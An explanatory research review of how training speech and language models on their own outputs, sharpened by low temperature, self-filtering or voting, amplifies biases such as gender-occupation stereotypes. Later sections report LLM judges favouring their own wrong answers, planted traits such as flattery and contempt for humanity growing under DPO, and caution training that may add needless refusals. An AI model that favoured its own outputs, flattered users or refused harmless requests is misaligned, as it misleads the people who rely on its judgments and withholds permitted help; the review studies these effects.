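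When the candidates read identical scripts and only their voices differed, Gemini-3-Pro's rate of fair answers fell to 4.0%. Some of this unfairness came from the format, which asked the models to choose without offering a neutral option. Adding one raised the average rate for voice-only differences from 2.8% to 14.3%, still low. Some of the unfair choices also followed a pattern, as Gemini-3-Flash leaned towards the stereotype on all five kinds of comparison, including gendered occupations and accents associated with crime.

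### An experiment that would isolate the targets

None of these studies can tell us what self-generated targets do to social bias. They compare finished systems, which differ from their backbones in training data, encoders and often the language model's weights. A direct test would use one frozen backbone, one set of recordings and one adapter design, and train several copies of each version from different random seeds. The versions would differ only in their targets:

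1. The backbone's replies to plain transcripts.
2. The backbone's replies to transcripts with correct labels for gender, age and accent.
3. The backbone's replies to transcripts with the same labels shuffled among the speakers.
4. Another model's replies to the correctly labelled transcripts.

If the correct labels produce a larger gap between male and female speakers than plain transcripts do, bias does enter through the labels. The shuffled labels put just as many mentions of gender into the targets but break the link with the voice, so they test whether that link matters. The replies from another model test whether it matters which model writes the targets.

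For the baseline, the original backbone would answer the written requests twice, once with the speaker's gender stated and once without it. The second set of answers would show how it responds to a user whose gender is unknown.

Such a test needs a lot of answers. Suppose about 30% of replies recommend nursing, and the gap between women and men is 10 percentage points in writing and 16 in speech. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those two gaps at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,800 independent answers from each of four groups: women and men, in writing and in speech. Using the same requests in all four groups would reduce that number.

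*When Voice Matters* (2025) found that speech models' preference for certain answer positions in multiple-choice questions can differ with the speaker's gender, so researchers should test every order of the options, as *Personalization Without Stereotyping* does. *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* (2025) reports that LLaMA-Omni models trained to give unbiased answers on one multiple-choice test declined to choose on another, and that the training carried over inconsistently to long answers. The experiment should therefore include open requests for career or salary advice as well as multiple-choice questions.

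Real voices would be better than synthetic ones, and they should be easier to collect than they were for *RedVox* because the speakers would be asking harmless questions, such as one about retraining for a new job. Only half of the *RedVox* participants allowed the public release of their recordings, and most felt uncomfortable about releasing their voices with harmful content.

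## How decoding and self-selection strengthen a bias in one round

Training on the backbone's replies in their original proportions leaves a bias about as strong as it was. But developers often choose among the backbone's answers, either by making the sampler favour likely words or by keeping only the answers that score best. These choices can turn a mild preference into a near-certainty in the targets before training starts.

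### What a low temperature does to a preference

The sampling *temperature* controls how strongly a model favours its likelier tokens when it generates text. If the model gives token *i* the probability $p_i$, sampling at temperature *T* uses

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature *T* raises the ratio between any two of them to the power 1/*T*. Suppose the backbone's probabilities for two words are in the ratio 60:40, or 1.5. At temperature 0.5 the ratio becomes 1.5², or 2.25, which is about 69:31. At 0.05 it becomes 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, which is about 99.97:0.03.

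Lu and colleagues generated the training targets for DeSTA2.5-Audio at a temperature of 0.05. They set top-p, a cut-off that can exclude unlikely tokens, to 1.0, which excludes none, so any sharpening came from the temperature. The 60:40 preference is an invented example and isn't evidence that the model has such a bias.

The effect on a gap between two groups is less predictable. The last two columns below assume that the backbone recommends either nursing or one other job, and recommends nursing to women more often than to men.

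| Temperature | Share of a word that starts at 60% | Gap when the rates start at 55% and 45% | Gap when the rates start at 40% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 69% | 19.8 points | 15.3 points |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 96.4 points | 0.03 points |

At the lowest temperature, when the rates for women and men start on either side of one half, almost every woman and hardly any man is advised to try nursing. When both rates start below one half, nearly everyone is advised to take the other job, and the gap nearly vanishes. A developer who looked only at the gap would conclude that the targets were fair, even though nearly all the nursing recommendations had disappeared.

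Temperature also acts on the probabilities of individual words rather than meanings. Suppose the next word has a 40% chance of being "nursing", 30% of being "engineering" and 30% of being "programming". At a temperature of 1, 60% of answers name a technical job. At 0.05, the sampler picks "nursing" 99.4% of the time, because the technical answers split their probability between two words.

Greedy decoding would hide this change in the finished model, because it always picks the likeliest token and the original backbone would already give the 60% word every time. Lu and colleagues used greedy decoding in all their evaluations. Sampling both models at temperature 1 would reveal the difference, though it might be smaller than the calculation suggests, since the backbone is frozen and the adapter can sharpen the backbone's answers only through the audio vectors. Training one adapter on targets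 generated at temperature 1 and another on targets generated at 0.05, both from the same descriptions, would show how much of the sharpening carries over to the finished model.

### Self-improvement as sharpening

Developers can also generate several answers and pick one. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines *sharpening* as any process that shifts a model towards answers it scores highly itself. The score, or self-reward, might be the answer's probability, the model's confidence, the answer's agreement with the model's other answers, or the rating the model gives when prompted to act as a judge. The paper treats low-temperature and greedy decoding as token-by-token approximations of sharpening.

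One version makes the link to temperature exact. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ be the original model's probability for the whole answer *y* to the prompt *x*. Reinforcement learning rewards the new model for answers with a high log-probability under the original, minus a penalty of *β* times the KL divergence from the original. The best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

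This is equivalent to sampling whole answers at temperature *β*/(1 + *β*). With *β* = 1, the exponent is 2, so a 60:40 preference between two answers again becomes 69:31.

Sharpening can't add knowledge to the model, but it can make existing knowledge easier to use. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be intractable. Greedy decoding may miss it, because a likely first word can lead to an unlikely answer. Greedy decoding is guaranteed to find the most probable answer only if that answer has more than half of the total probability.

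Huang and colleagues tested the idea by sampling 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and keeping the one with the highest probability. This beat ordinary sampling in every combination of model and task, and often beat greedy decoding. The rule worked because correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. They then fine-tuned two models on the selected answers. Relative to greedy decoding by the original model, Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19.2% on competition mathematics, 12.5% on logic puzzles and 1.8% on school mathematics. These figures slightly overstate the gains because they come from the best checkpoint in each training run.

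Drawing more samples sometimes made the answers worse. With a weak model, probability was a poor guide to correctness. GPT-3.5 had a different problem on school mathematics. Short answers tend to have higher probabilities because they have fewer tokens, so choosing the most probable answer favoured short ones that left out useful reasoning steps. The theory guarantees only that the model moves towards the answer to which it already assigns the highest probability, even if that answer is wrong or prejudiced.

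The theory also suggests that it takes few samples to entrench a common prejudice. The most likely answer has to appear among the samples before anyone can select it, so the number of samples needed grows with 1 divided by its probability. A developer needs on the order of a thousand samples to find a correct chain of reasoning that has a probability of one in a thousand. A stereotyped answer with a probability of 60% appears at least once in five samples 99% of the time, so a rule that keeps the most likely of the five would almost always select it.

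### When the majority is wrong

Majority voting strengthens a bias more slowly. If each answer has a 60% chance of being stereotyped, a majority vote over five answers gives a stereotyped result 68% of the time, and a vote over 101 answers does so about 98% of the time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways in which a vote can go wrong. A small sample may happen to miss the model's usual answer, or the usual answer may itself be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, let *ρ* be the chance that one sampled answer is correct, *m* the number of votes and *γ* a positive margin. Then

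$$\rho \ge \tfrac12 + \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{error}) \le e^{-2m\gamma^2}, \qquad \rho \le \tfrac12 - \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{error}) \ge 1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

More votes reduce only sampling error. When the model is usually wrong, they make the wrong label nearly certain to win, and the vote looks just as decisive as a correct one. Wang and colleagues point out that telling the two apart generally requires outside information.

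On benchmark questions, the majority answer is right often enough to be useful for training. *CoRE* (2026) reports that training on majority votes raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, and that its own rule, which also weighs confidence and the agreement between answers, raised it by 21.7. Stereotypes are harder to handle this way, because a model's usual answer to a question about women and nursing may be common only because its training text was prejudiced, and voting can't reveal that.

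Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that majority-vote training on mathematics left most models about as harmful as before. They also found that adding harmful requests to the training mostly strengthened whichever response was already dominant, usually refusal, and somewhat reduced reasoning accuracy.

### Rewarding the most confident answers

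van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, used confidence as the reward. For each question, the model wrote ten answers, each starting with a different one of its ten likeliest first tokens. Confidence was the average difference in probability between the top two tokens across the final answer. The researchers ranked the answers by confidence, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used it to train the language model.

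Accuracy usually improved. The small model Phi-2's accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 54.5% to 61.1%, and its calibration error, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from 25.1 to 19.6 percentage points. When the researchers trained directly on the same rankings, without the separate reward model, accuracy rose to 59.8% but calibration error grew to 30.9 points. So rewarding confidence can make a model overconfident, but it doesn't always.

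They also checked for side effects with prompts from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. GPT-4o compared answers from before and after training.

| Training questions | Share of comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50.73% |
| Commonsense | 51.82% |
| XSTest prompts | 63.24% |

Van Niekerk and colleagues conclude that training on ordinary tasks doesn't amplify bias, and that training on XSTest reinforces caution and may improve safety. The near-even results are evidence against the idea that any self-selection makes a model worse at everything, but they are weak evidence about social bias. XSTest measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, not how it treats women and men, and a win rate near 50% could hide changes that cancel out. More caution on XSTest could also mean more needless refusals.

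The third row suggests that the choice of training prompts matters, because behaviour on the XSTest prompts shifted noticeably only when the model trained on them. By the same reasoning, training on sharpened targets about helicopters probably carries little risk of strengthening a gender stereotype, while training on sharpened career advice carries more. Van Niekerk and colleagues warn that the method may reinforce confident errors and the model's stylistic preferences.

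### When a model judges its own answers

Instead of using probabilities, a developer can prompt the backbone to judge its own answers and drop the bad ones. Suppose the judge keeps 90% of the stereotyped answers and 60% of the others. A 60:40 split between stereotyped and other answers then becomes 69:31, the same shift as sampling at temperature 0.5. If the judge kept more of the other answers instead, the split would shift away from the stereotype.

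Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied self-preference in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, coding and factual questions with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, judging each pair twice with the order reversed. Strong models mostly preferred their own answers because these were better. On competition mathematics, when only one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time, compared with 73% on factual questions.

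Those figures may overstate favouritism, because a judge that can't solve a problem may fail to recognise the right solution whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The rest was unevenly spread. Qwen2.5-72B was still 20 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's on competition mathematics, and 19 points more likely on factual questions, although these figures rest on only 20 and 50 questions respectively.

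Self-preference also depends on what the judge's prompt says about the source of the answers and the judge's own identity. In Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, it disappeared when the source of each choice was hidden. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found a related effect with model names. GPT-4o paired good words with its own name when the system prompt correctly identified it as GPT-4o, and with Gemini's name when the prompt identified it as Gemini. A filter's prompt should therefore leave out who wrote the answers.

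A false target does the same damage whether the judge passed it because its style was familiar or because the judge couldn't work out the right answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models that checked their own answers to questions about medical images, and found that the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was correct. At that ratio, a filter that rejected 5% of the correct answers would let through about 75% of the wrong ones.

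Writing the questions can introduce a bias too. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in four less widely used languages, such as Bemba and Aymara, and then judge all three models' translations into English. On average, each model ranked itself first. The table shows how many places higher each model ranked in its own test than in the other two models' tests.

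| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts, while a separate metric scores the translations | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Writes the texts and judges the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The two roles compounded each other, which is a reason for concern about systems like ALARM's prompt filter, where one model both writes and checks the prompts. However, the bias was close to zero for open-ended conversation in English and Korean, and most self-generated speech targets are in English.

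### Remedies within one round

Sampling at temperature 1 removes the distortion from decoding. Even with one answer per recording, a 60:40 preference stays at roughly 60:40 across many similar recordings. However, the answers contain more mistakes. In Huang and colleagues' tests, single samples were less accurate than the most likely of 50 samples. A sensible compromise might be to use a low temperature for questions with one right answer, such as which animal is barking, and a temperature of 1 for open requests, such as career advice. Nobody seems to have tested this on audio targets.

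Sampling several answers per input also helps, provided the developer keeps them all. If ten answers split six to four, training on all ten preserves that ratio, while training only on the majority answer discards the minority. The split can also guide training. When Wang and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 83 mathematics problems, some sets were nearly unanimous and others badly divided. Their training method makes more cautious updates on the divided sets, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 tests. But it corrects only for unstable votes, so a unanimous wrong answer still gets full weight.

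Selecting test texts for variety instead of quality reduced the advantage a model gained from having written them. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts with the 50 most repetitive. With the varied texts, the advantage fell from 0.24 to 0.17 places for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and disappeared for Claude. Varied prompts and targets might bring a similar benefit in speech training, but that is an extrapolation from translation.

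The evidence favours an independent filter over a self-filter. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models tend to accept wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, and that checking by a model from another family helps more. The gain shrinks as the two models' solutions become more similar. A larger Llama is therefore a doubtful filter for a Llama backbone, even though it may write good targets. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) likewise cites several studies in which judges favoured their own family. Longer reasoning before the verdict is a less dependable remedy. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but the results were inconsistent with Roytburg and colleagues' control in place, and the preference seemed to increase in Qwen models.

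An unrelated filter model may still share the backbone's stereotypes because both learned from similar text. The simplest safeguard is to count each kind of answer before and after filtering. If 60% of the career advice to women recommends nursing before the filter and 69% after it, the filter has strengthened the preference, even if it is considered accurate.

Counting can show that a preference has grown, but checking whether the original answers were right takes some labelled data, such as recordings with known background sounds, or ambiguous questions where the right response is that nobody can tell. The labels may be more useful for checking than for training. In van Niekerk and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained on human preferences picked the better of two mathematics answers 97% of the time, against 76% and 81% for the two trained on confidence alone. Yet Qwen2.5 7B solved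 46.8% of school mathematics problems after training with the human-preference reward model, compared with 58.6% after training with its own confidence.

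## What happens when the trained model writes the next targets

In systems like DeSTA2.5-Audio, a frozen backbone writes every target before training, so there is only one round of generating targets and training on them. Results about repeated rounds apply to a speech model only if it generates targets again after training and the training has changed what it generates. CORD and X-OPD come closer to this, since their models learn from answers to speech that they generate during training. The measurements below of bias over several rounds all come from text models.

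### Random drift and directed amplification

Suppose a model recommends nursing in 60% of its answers. It writes *N* answers, and the next model learns exactly the proportion that they contain. With 100 answers, the count might be 57 or 64 instead of 60, and the next round starts from there. Nothing pushes the share up or down, so its average over many repeats of the experiment stays at 60%. But any single chain wanders, and if it ever reaches 0% or 100% it stays there, because the other answer has disappeared from the training data. If *p* is the share, *p*(1 − *p*) measures the variety of the answers, and its expected value shrinks a little each round:

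$$E[p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})] = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)p_t(1-p_t)$$

The model's preferences drift randomly, so one that starts at 60% has a 60% chance of eventually reaching 100% and a 40% chance of falling to 0%.

Unlike drift, sampling at a low temperature pushes every chain in the same direction. At temperature 0.8, each round raises the ratio of the two answers' probabilities to the power 1.25. The last two columns of the table assume enough answers to make drift negligible.

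| Rounds | Drift, 100 answers a round: expected share | Drift: expected variety | Temperature 0.8: share | Temperature 0.8: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.240 | 60% | 0.240 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.238 | 62% | 0.235 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.228 | 78% | 0.174 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.217 | 98% | 0.022 |

A shift of 2 points in one round would be easy to miss, but ten such rounds nearly eliminate the minority answer. Writing more answers per round makes drift negligible (with 10,000 answers, ten rounds remove only 0.1% of the variety) but doesn't correct the effect of the temperature. Repeating the whole loop with different random seeds can distinguish drift from directed amplification, because drift moves the runs in different directions and directed amplification moves them all to roughly the same place.

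### Iterated learning

Real models don't copy the proportions in their training data exactly, because what they learn also depends on the probabilities they assigned beforehand. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out how this affects a chain of idealised learners. Each learner hears some utterances from the previous one, infers which language that learner speaks, and produces utterances for the next. All of them start with the same *prior*, the probabilities they give to the possible languages before hearing anything, and update it by Bayes' rule.

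If each learner then samples a language from its updated probabilities, the distribution of languages in the chain converges to the prior. A language with a prior probability of 60% eventually appears 60% of the time, whatever language the first learner spoke. This happens because every learner applies the prior again, while the first learner's data enter the chain only once.

The result changes if each learner picks the likeliest language. Griffiths and Kalish use an example with two languages, in which each learner sees one object and hears whether the speaker has a word for it. Let *s* be the share of objects on which the languages agree and *ε* the speakers' error rate. As long as *ε* is smaller than the prior probability of the less favoured language, the favoured language's long-run share is

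$$\theta = \frac{s+(1-s)\varepsilon}{s+2(1-s)\varepsilon}$$

With *s* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.05, this is about 95%. The prior doesn't appear in the formula, so a prior of 51% grows to 95% just as a prior of 60% does. When the languages agree on the object, the learner finds out nothing about which language is spoken, so it always picks the favourite, however small its lead. If the first learner speaks the less favoured language, the favourite's share still reaches 87% within three generations.

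The analogy with language models is loose, but it suggests that if every model starts from the same weights and samples freely, the loop may settle near the starting model's preferences. This could even remove a trait that somebody planted in the first round of data. The analogy also suggests that repeatedly favouring the most likely answer can make those preferences much stronger than they were in the starting model.

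Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, extended the theory to language models. They added a stage between learning and producing, in which some check rules out part of the possible hypotheses. A hypothesis *h* here can be an explicit rule or something vaguer, such as a preference for concise answers. If $P_0$ is the prior and $H_{\text{eff}}$ the set of hypotheses that pass the check, their main result is that after enough generations the model's belief concentrates on one hypothesis:

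$$P_t(h) \to \mathbf{1}(h = h^*), \qquad h^* \text{ a peak of } P_0 \text{ within } H_{\text{eff}}$$

The result requires that all generations share the same prior, pass on their knowledge as examples, and each pick the most probable hypothesis before writing new examples. Applying it to a language model also requires that the model learn from the examples in its prompt roughly according to Bayes' rule. For methods that change the weights, Ren and colleagues argue only that training makes the predecessor's answers more likely, which has an effect in the same direction.

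The assumption that matters most is that learners pick the most probable hypothesis. Learners who sampled hypotheses in proportion to their probability would converge on the prior, not on its peak. Even learners who pick the most probable hypothesis don't necessarily all settle on the same one. In Griffiths and Kalish's example, the weaker language survives at about 5% because speakers' mistakes keep reintroducing it.

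The experiments support the claim that bias grows over generations, at least under the conditions tested. In one, language models inferred from examples which objects could switch on a light, then wrote new examples for the next copy of the same model, whose weights stayed the same. To plant a bias, Ren and colleagues named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Over the generations, the models became more confident that the screen could not switch on the light. Their confidence grew more slowly when the examples carried strong evidence about the other objects. With weaker evidence, it approached certainty at five of the six bias strengths tested.

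They also ran a loop that did change the model's weights. Llama 2 7B wrote several responses to each prompt, and another model ranked them by helpfulness. They then trained Llama on the best and worst responses using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes a chosen answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The responses kept getting longer and ended up much longer than those of a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human preferences. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth without much loss of helpfulness, but a stricter instruction to favour brevity made the responses less helpful. Since language models used as judges often rate long answers higher, the bias towards length may have come partly from the judge.

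### From model collapse to bias

Early research on such loops mostly asked whether the models would break down. In *model collapse*, a model gradually loses the ability to represent the original data, starting with the rare parts. As *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) recounts, Taori and Hashimoto had already shown that feedback loops can amplify a dataset's biases.

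Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, used logic expressions, whose correctness they could check unambiguously. The models in their loop kept producing correct output, but it became less varied. Wang (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, found that GPT-2 leaned further to the political right over successive rounds, even when countermeasures reduced the collapse. Different sets of neurons seemed to cause the bias and the collapse. These models are old or small, but the distinction is still useful, because a test of fluency or correctness could miss a growing bias.

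### A gender gap over five rounds

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tracked such a prejudice round by round. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote its own biographies at temperature 0.9 and was trained on those.

In the seeded version, each biography began with the first 30 tokens of a human one, so nearly half of the average text was human-written. In the few-shot version, the model read three human biographies and then wrote a complete new one. Proskurina and colleagues ran both versions in two ways, starting each round either from the previous round's weights or from the same earlier model.

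In the bias test, the model read human-written biographies that it hadn't trained on and chose between two professions for each, such as nurse and physician. The gap for a profession is the model's accuracy on biographies of men minus its accuracy on biographies of women. The table shows the root mean square of these gaps in percentage points, a kind of average that gives large gaps more weight.

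| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies, used again | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | not run |
| Seeded, weights carried over | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Few-shot, weights carried over | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Seeded, restarted each round | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
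| Few-shot, restarted each round | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Training on human text didn't widen the gap, but all four kinds of model-written text widened it by about 3 to 4 points in the first round. With seeded text and a restart, the gap was almost the same in round 5 as in round 1, which looks like a one-time increase rather than a bias that compounds. When the weights carried over, the gap for seeded text widened again in round 4.

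The few-shot version with carried-over weights ended with almost the same gender bias it began with, but it had also become less accurate. Its accuracy at choosing professions fell from 80.1% to 71.7%, and its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 42.1% to 24.6%, about what guessing gives. A model that guesses more tends to treat men and women more alike, so the return to the starting level of bias was not a recovery.

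Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, since the seeded model with carried-over weights lost only 0.2 points on MMLU while its gap grew by 2.7. Later rounds are harder to interpret. Four more rounds on human text lowered MMLU to 34.6%, and four on seeded text lowered it to 33.8%, so most of that decline had little to do with who wrote the text. Perplexity improved throughout, but the researchers measured it on each round's training data, which may have become easier to predict.

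The average also hides large differences between professions. In the seeded version with carried-over weights, the gap in favour of male attorneys grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points, and the gap in favour of female nurses grew from 8.8 to 42.8. For interior designers, the gap in favour of women started at 30.1, peaked at 49.3 in round 4 and ended at 20.7, yet the paper lists this profession among those where the bias grew.

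Other tests also gave conflicting results. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares stereotyped sentences with near-identical alternatives, the same model rated the stereotyped sentence more likely in 57.8% of pairs at the start, 61.3% after one round and 55.6% after five. On SoFA, another likelihood test, its bias score doubled. Scores in the human-text row change by up to 2 points without any model-written data, and the paper gives no error bars, so small differences between rounds are weak evidence. The increases for nurses and attorneys are much too large to explain that way, though they come from one small model and one dataset.

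### Rare words and constructions over ten rounds

Loops can also strengthen preferences unrelated to prejudice. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write 50,000 passages in each of ten generations, at temperature 0.8 and with a cut-off that excluded the least likely tokens. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on each generation's passages, as in Griffiths and Kalish's chains, where every learner starts with the same prior. They repeated each condition with five random seeds.

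They also tried two filters that each kept 70% of the passages. One kept a random selection, and the other kept the passages that a larger model, Llama 2 13B, scored highest. The scores were based on whether a reader could answer questions about the passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether its meaning survived summarising. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. Systematicity measures how consistently similar sentence structures express similar meanings, and COGS tests whether a model can work out the meaning of new combinations of familiar parts.

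| Measure | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 | Generation 10, random filter | Generation 10, quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular verb forms, English | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Systematicity | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| COGS accuracy | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

The irregular forms of rare verbs disappeared first. By the third generation "wrung" had become "wringed", while "went" mostly survived to the end. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

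Some of this is probably drift, which is severe for rare forms. A form that the model would use once in 50,000 passages has a 37% chance of not appearing in a given generation. Cutting the passages to 5,000 also made the changes happen sooner. But drift can't be the main explanation for the verbs. All five seeds ended with regularity between 0.85 and 0.89, so something was pushing every run towards regular forms.

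Temperature accounts for part of that push. After ten generations, regularity was 0.92 at temperature 0.5, 0.87 at 0.8 and 0.81 at 1.0. Even at 1.0, where sampling doesn't change a preference in a single round, regularity rose from 0.62 to 0.81 over ten. Perhaps the cut-off still removed the rarest forms, or the models learned irregular verbs imperfectly from few examples and used the regular pattern instead.

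Systematicity rose before it fell, which the theory of Ren and colleagues doesn't predict. Guo and colleagues think that repeated learning first makes the language more regular and then impoverishes it unless something rewards being understood. The early rise might also come from cleaning up messy starting text, so they ran the loop again from artificial text that was already perfectly regular. Systematicity still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is weak support, while the decline to 0.33 is much clearer.

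One of their measures seems to contradict their interpretation. The Zipf exponent, which describes how quickly word frequency drops with rank, fell from 1.07 to 0.82, and they treat this fall as a sign of a narrowing vocabulary. On those figures, the hundredth most common word went from about 140 times rarer than the most common word to about 44 times rarer, which is a more even spread of words. The evidence from verbs and constructions doesn't depend on this measure.

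### Traits that hold steady or fade

The strongest evidence against inevitable amplification comes from *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026). "Idempotent" means that repeating the step changes nothing further. The researchers gave a model one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and trained each new model on its predecessor's output. GPT-4o-mini rated the trait's strength from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, the rating rose at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

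Traits mostly held steady or faded when each cycle restarted from the original model and used ordinary fine-tuning on answers. With large enough data sets, a mystical, effusive tone persisted for 20 cycles without growing. Traits were amplified in a few settings, but small changes to the setup could prevent this. Superstitious optimism grew when Roe and colleagues introduced it with 24 examples, but when they used 26, it faded to almost nothing by the sixth cycle. Fine-tuning on free-form documents amplified traits in 12 of 270 runs. These runs usually became incoherent as well, and one model ended up replying almost entirely in lucky emojis.

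DPO gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, to imitate users who always like the newest version best. This setup deliberately amplifies change in one direction, since every comparison rewards moving further from the original. The traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous weights. They mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the original model, except with a constant learning rate and a lot of data, where the growth stopped after the second cycle.

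These results differ from the growing gender gap, which appeared even with restarts, partly because of the threshold for amplification. The overall gap in the biographies grew by at most about 7 points, which wouldn't have counted as amplification here, although the two scales aren't really comparable. The biases also had different origins. Roe and colleagues planted their traits, so going back to the original model pulled against them. Qwen already had stereotypes about professions before it read any biographies, with a gap of 10.3 points, so going back to the original model brought them back. Iterated learning would predict both outcomes, with planted traits fading towards the prior and a bias in the prior surviving. No experiment has tested this explanation by putting a planted bias and a pre-existing one through the same loop.

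### Writing the next targets from pictures or recordings

A model that describes pictures or recordings for its own next round of training can add mistakes of perception to its habits of language. If a photograph of a dinner table is too blurred to show whether there is a fork, the model has to rely on how often forks appear on dinner tables, like the learner who sees an object on which both languages agree. If it always writes the most likely description, it will mention a fork for every blurred table, and the next model will learn from captions that report forks with more certainty than the pictures justify. Clear pictures limit this effect, just as strong evidence slowed the growth of the bias about the screen.

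Repeated rounds of training can also help vision models when a developer designs the rounds for that purpose. Guo and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both cite a 2024 paper by Chenhao Zheng and others, in which iterated learning improved how large vision-language models handle combinations of familiar parts. The preference for regular patterns that gradually eliminates irregular forms such as "wrung" may be useful there. This result doesn't show that such training reduces invented objects, so a developer would have to count those separately after each round.

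### Original data, new data and outside checks

The simplest remedy is to keep some original answers in every round. Suppose a fraction *f* of the training data always has the original 60:40 split, and the rest comes from the latest model at temperature 0.8. If *S*(*p*) is the share after sampling at that temperature, then

$$p_{t+1} = 0.6f + (1-f)\,S(p_t)$$

| Original answers in each round | Where the 60% preference ends up |
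|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 63% |

So a small reserve of original data prevents one answer from taking over completely but still allows a large shift. In the same calculation, new human data split evenly between the two answers brings the preference down to 50:50 if it makes up more than a fifth of each round. New data with the old 60:40 split does no better than the original answers.

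Such mixing was a partial remedy in most of the experiments. Briesch and colleagues found that fresh data slowed the loss of variety but didn't stop it. Wang found that neither preserving original data nor accumulating data from all rounds stopped the growth of political bias. In the biographies, the gender gap grew even though people had written nearly half of the seeded text.

Another experiment by Ren and colleagues shows how a reserve of original examples can get diluted. They had a model invent acronyms, starting from 20 examples of which 10% to 50% were common words. When each generation learned only from the last, common words made up 85% of the final acronyms on average. When each learned from a random sample of all earlier acronyms, including the original examples, they made up 84%. Each generation adds 20 new examples, so the original ones soon become a small part of the pool. Letting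 through only uncommon acronyms kept the final share at 35%, close to the starting average of 30%.

Using more data in each round reduces drift. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved that slightly and steadily lengthening the training sessions can keep a chain of learners from losing what the first one knew. The drift formula helps explain why. If the number of answers starts at 100 and doubles every round, the total expected loss of variety never exceeds about 2%. But larger samples can't correct a temperature or a filter that favours one answer.

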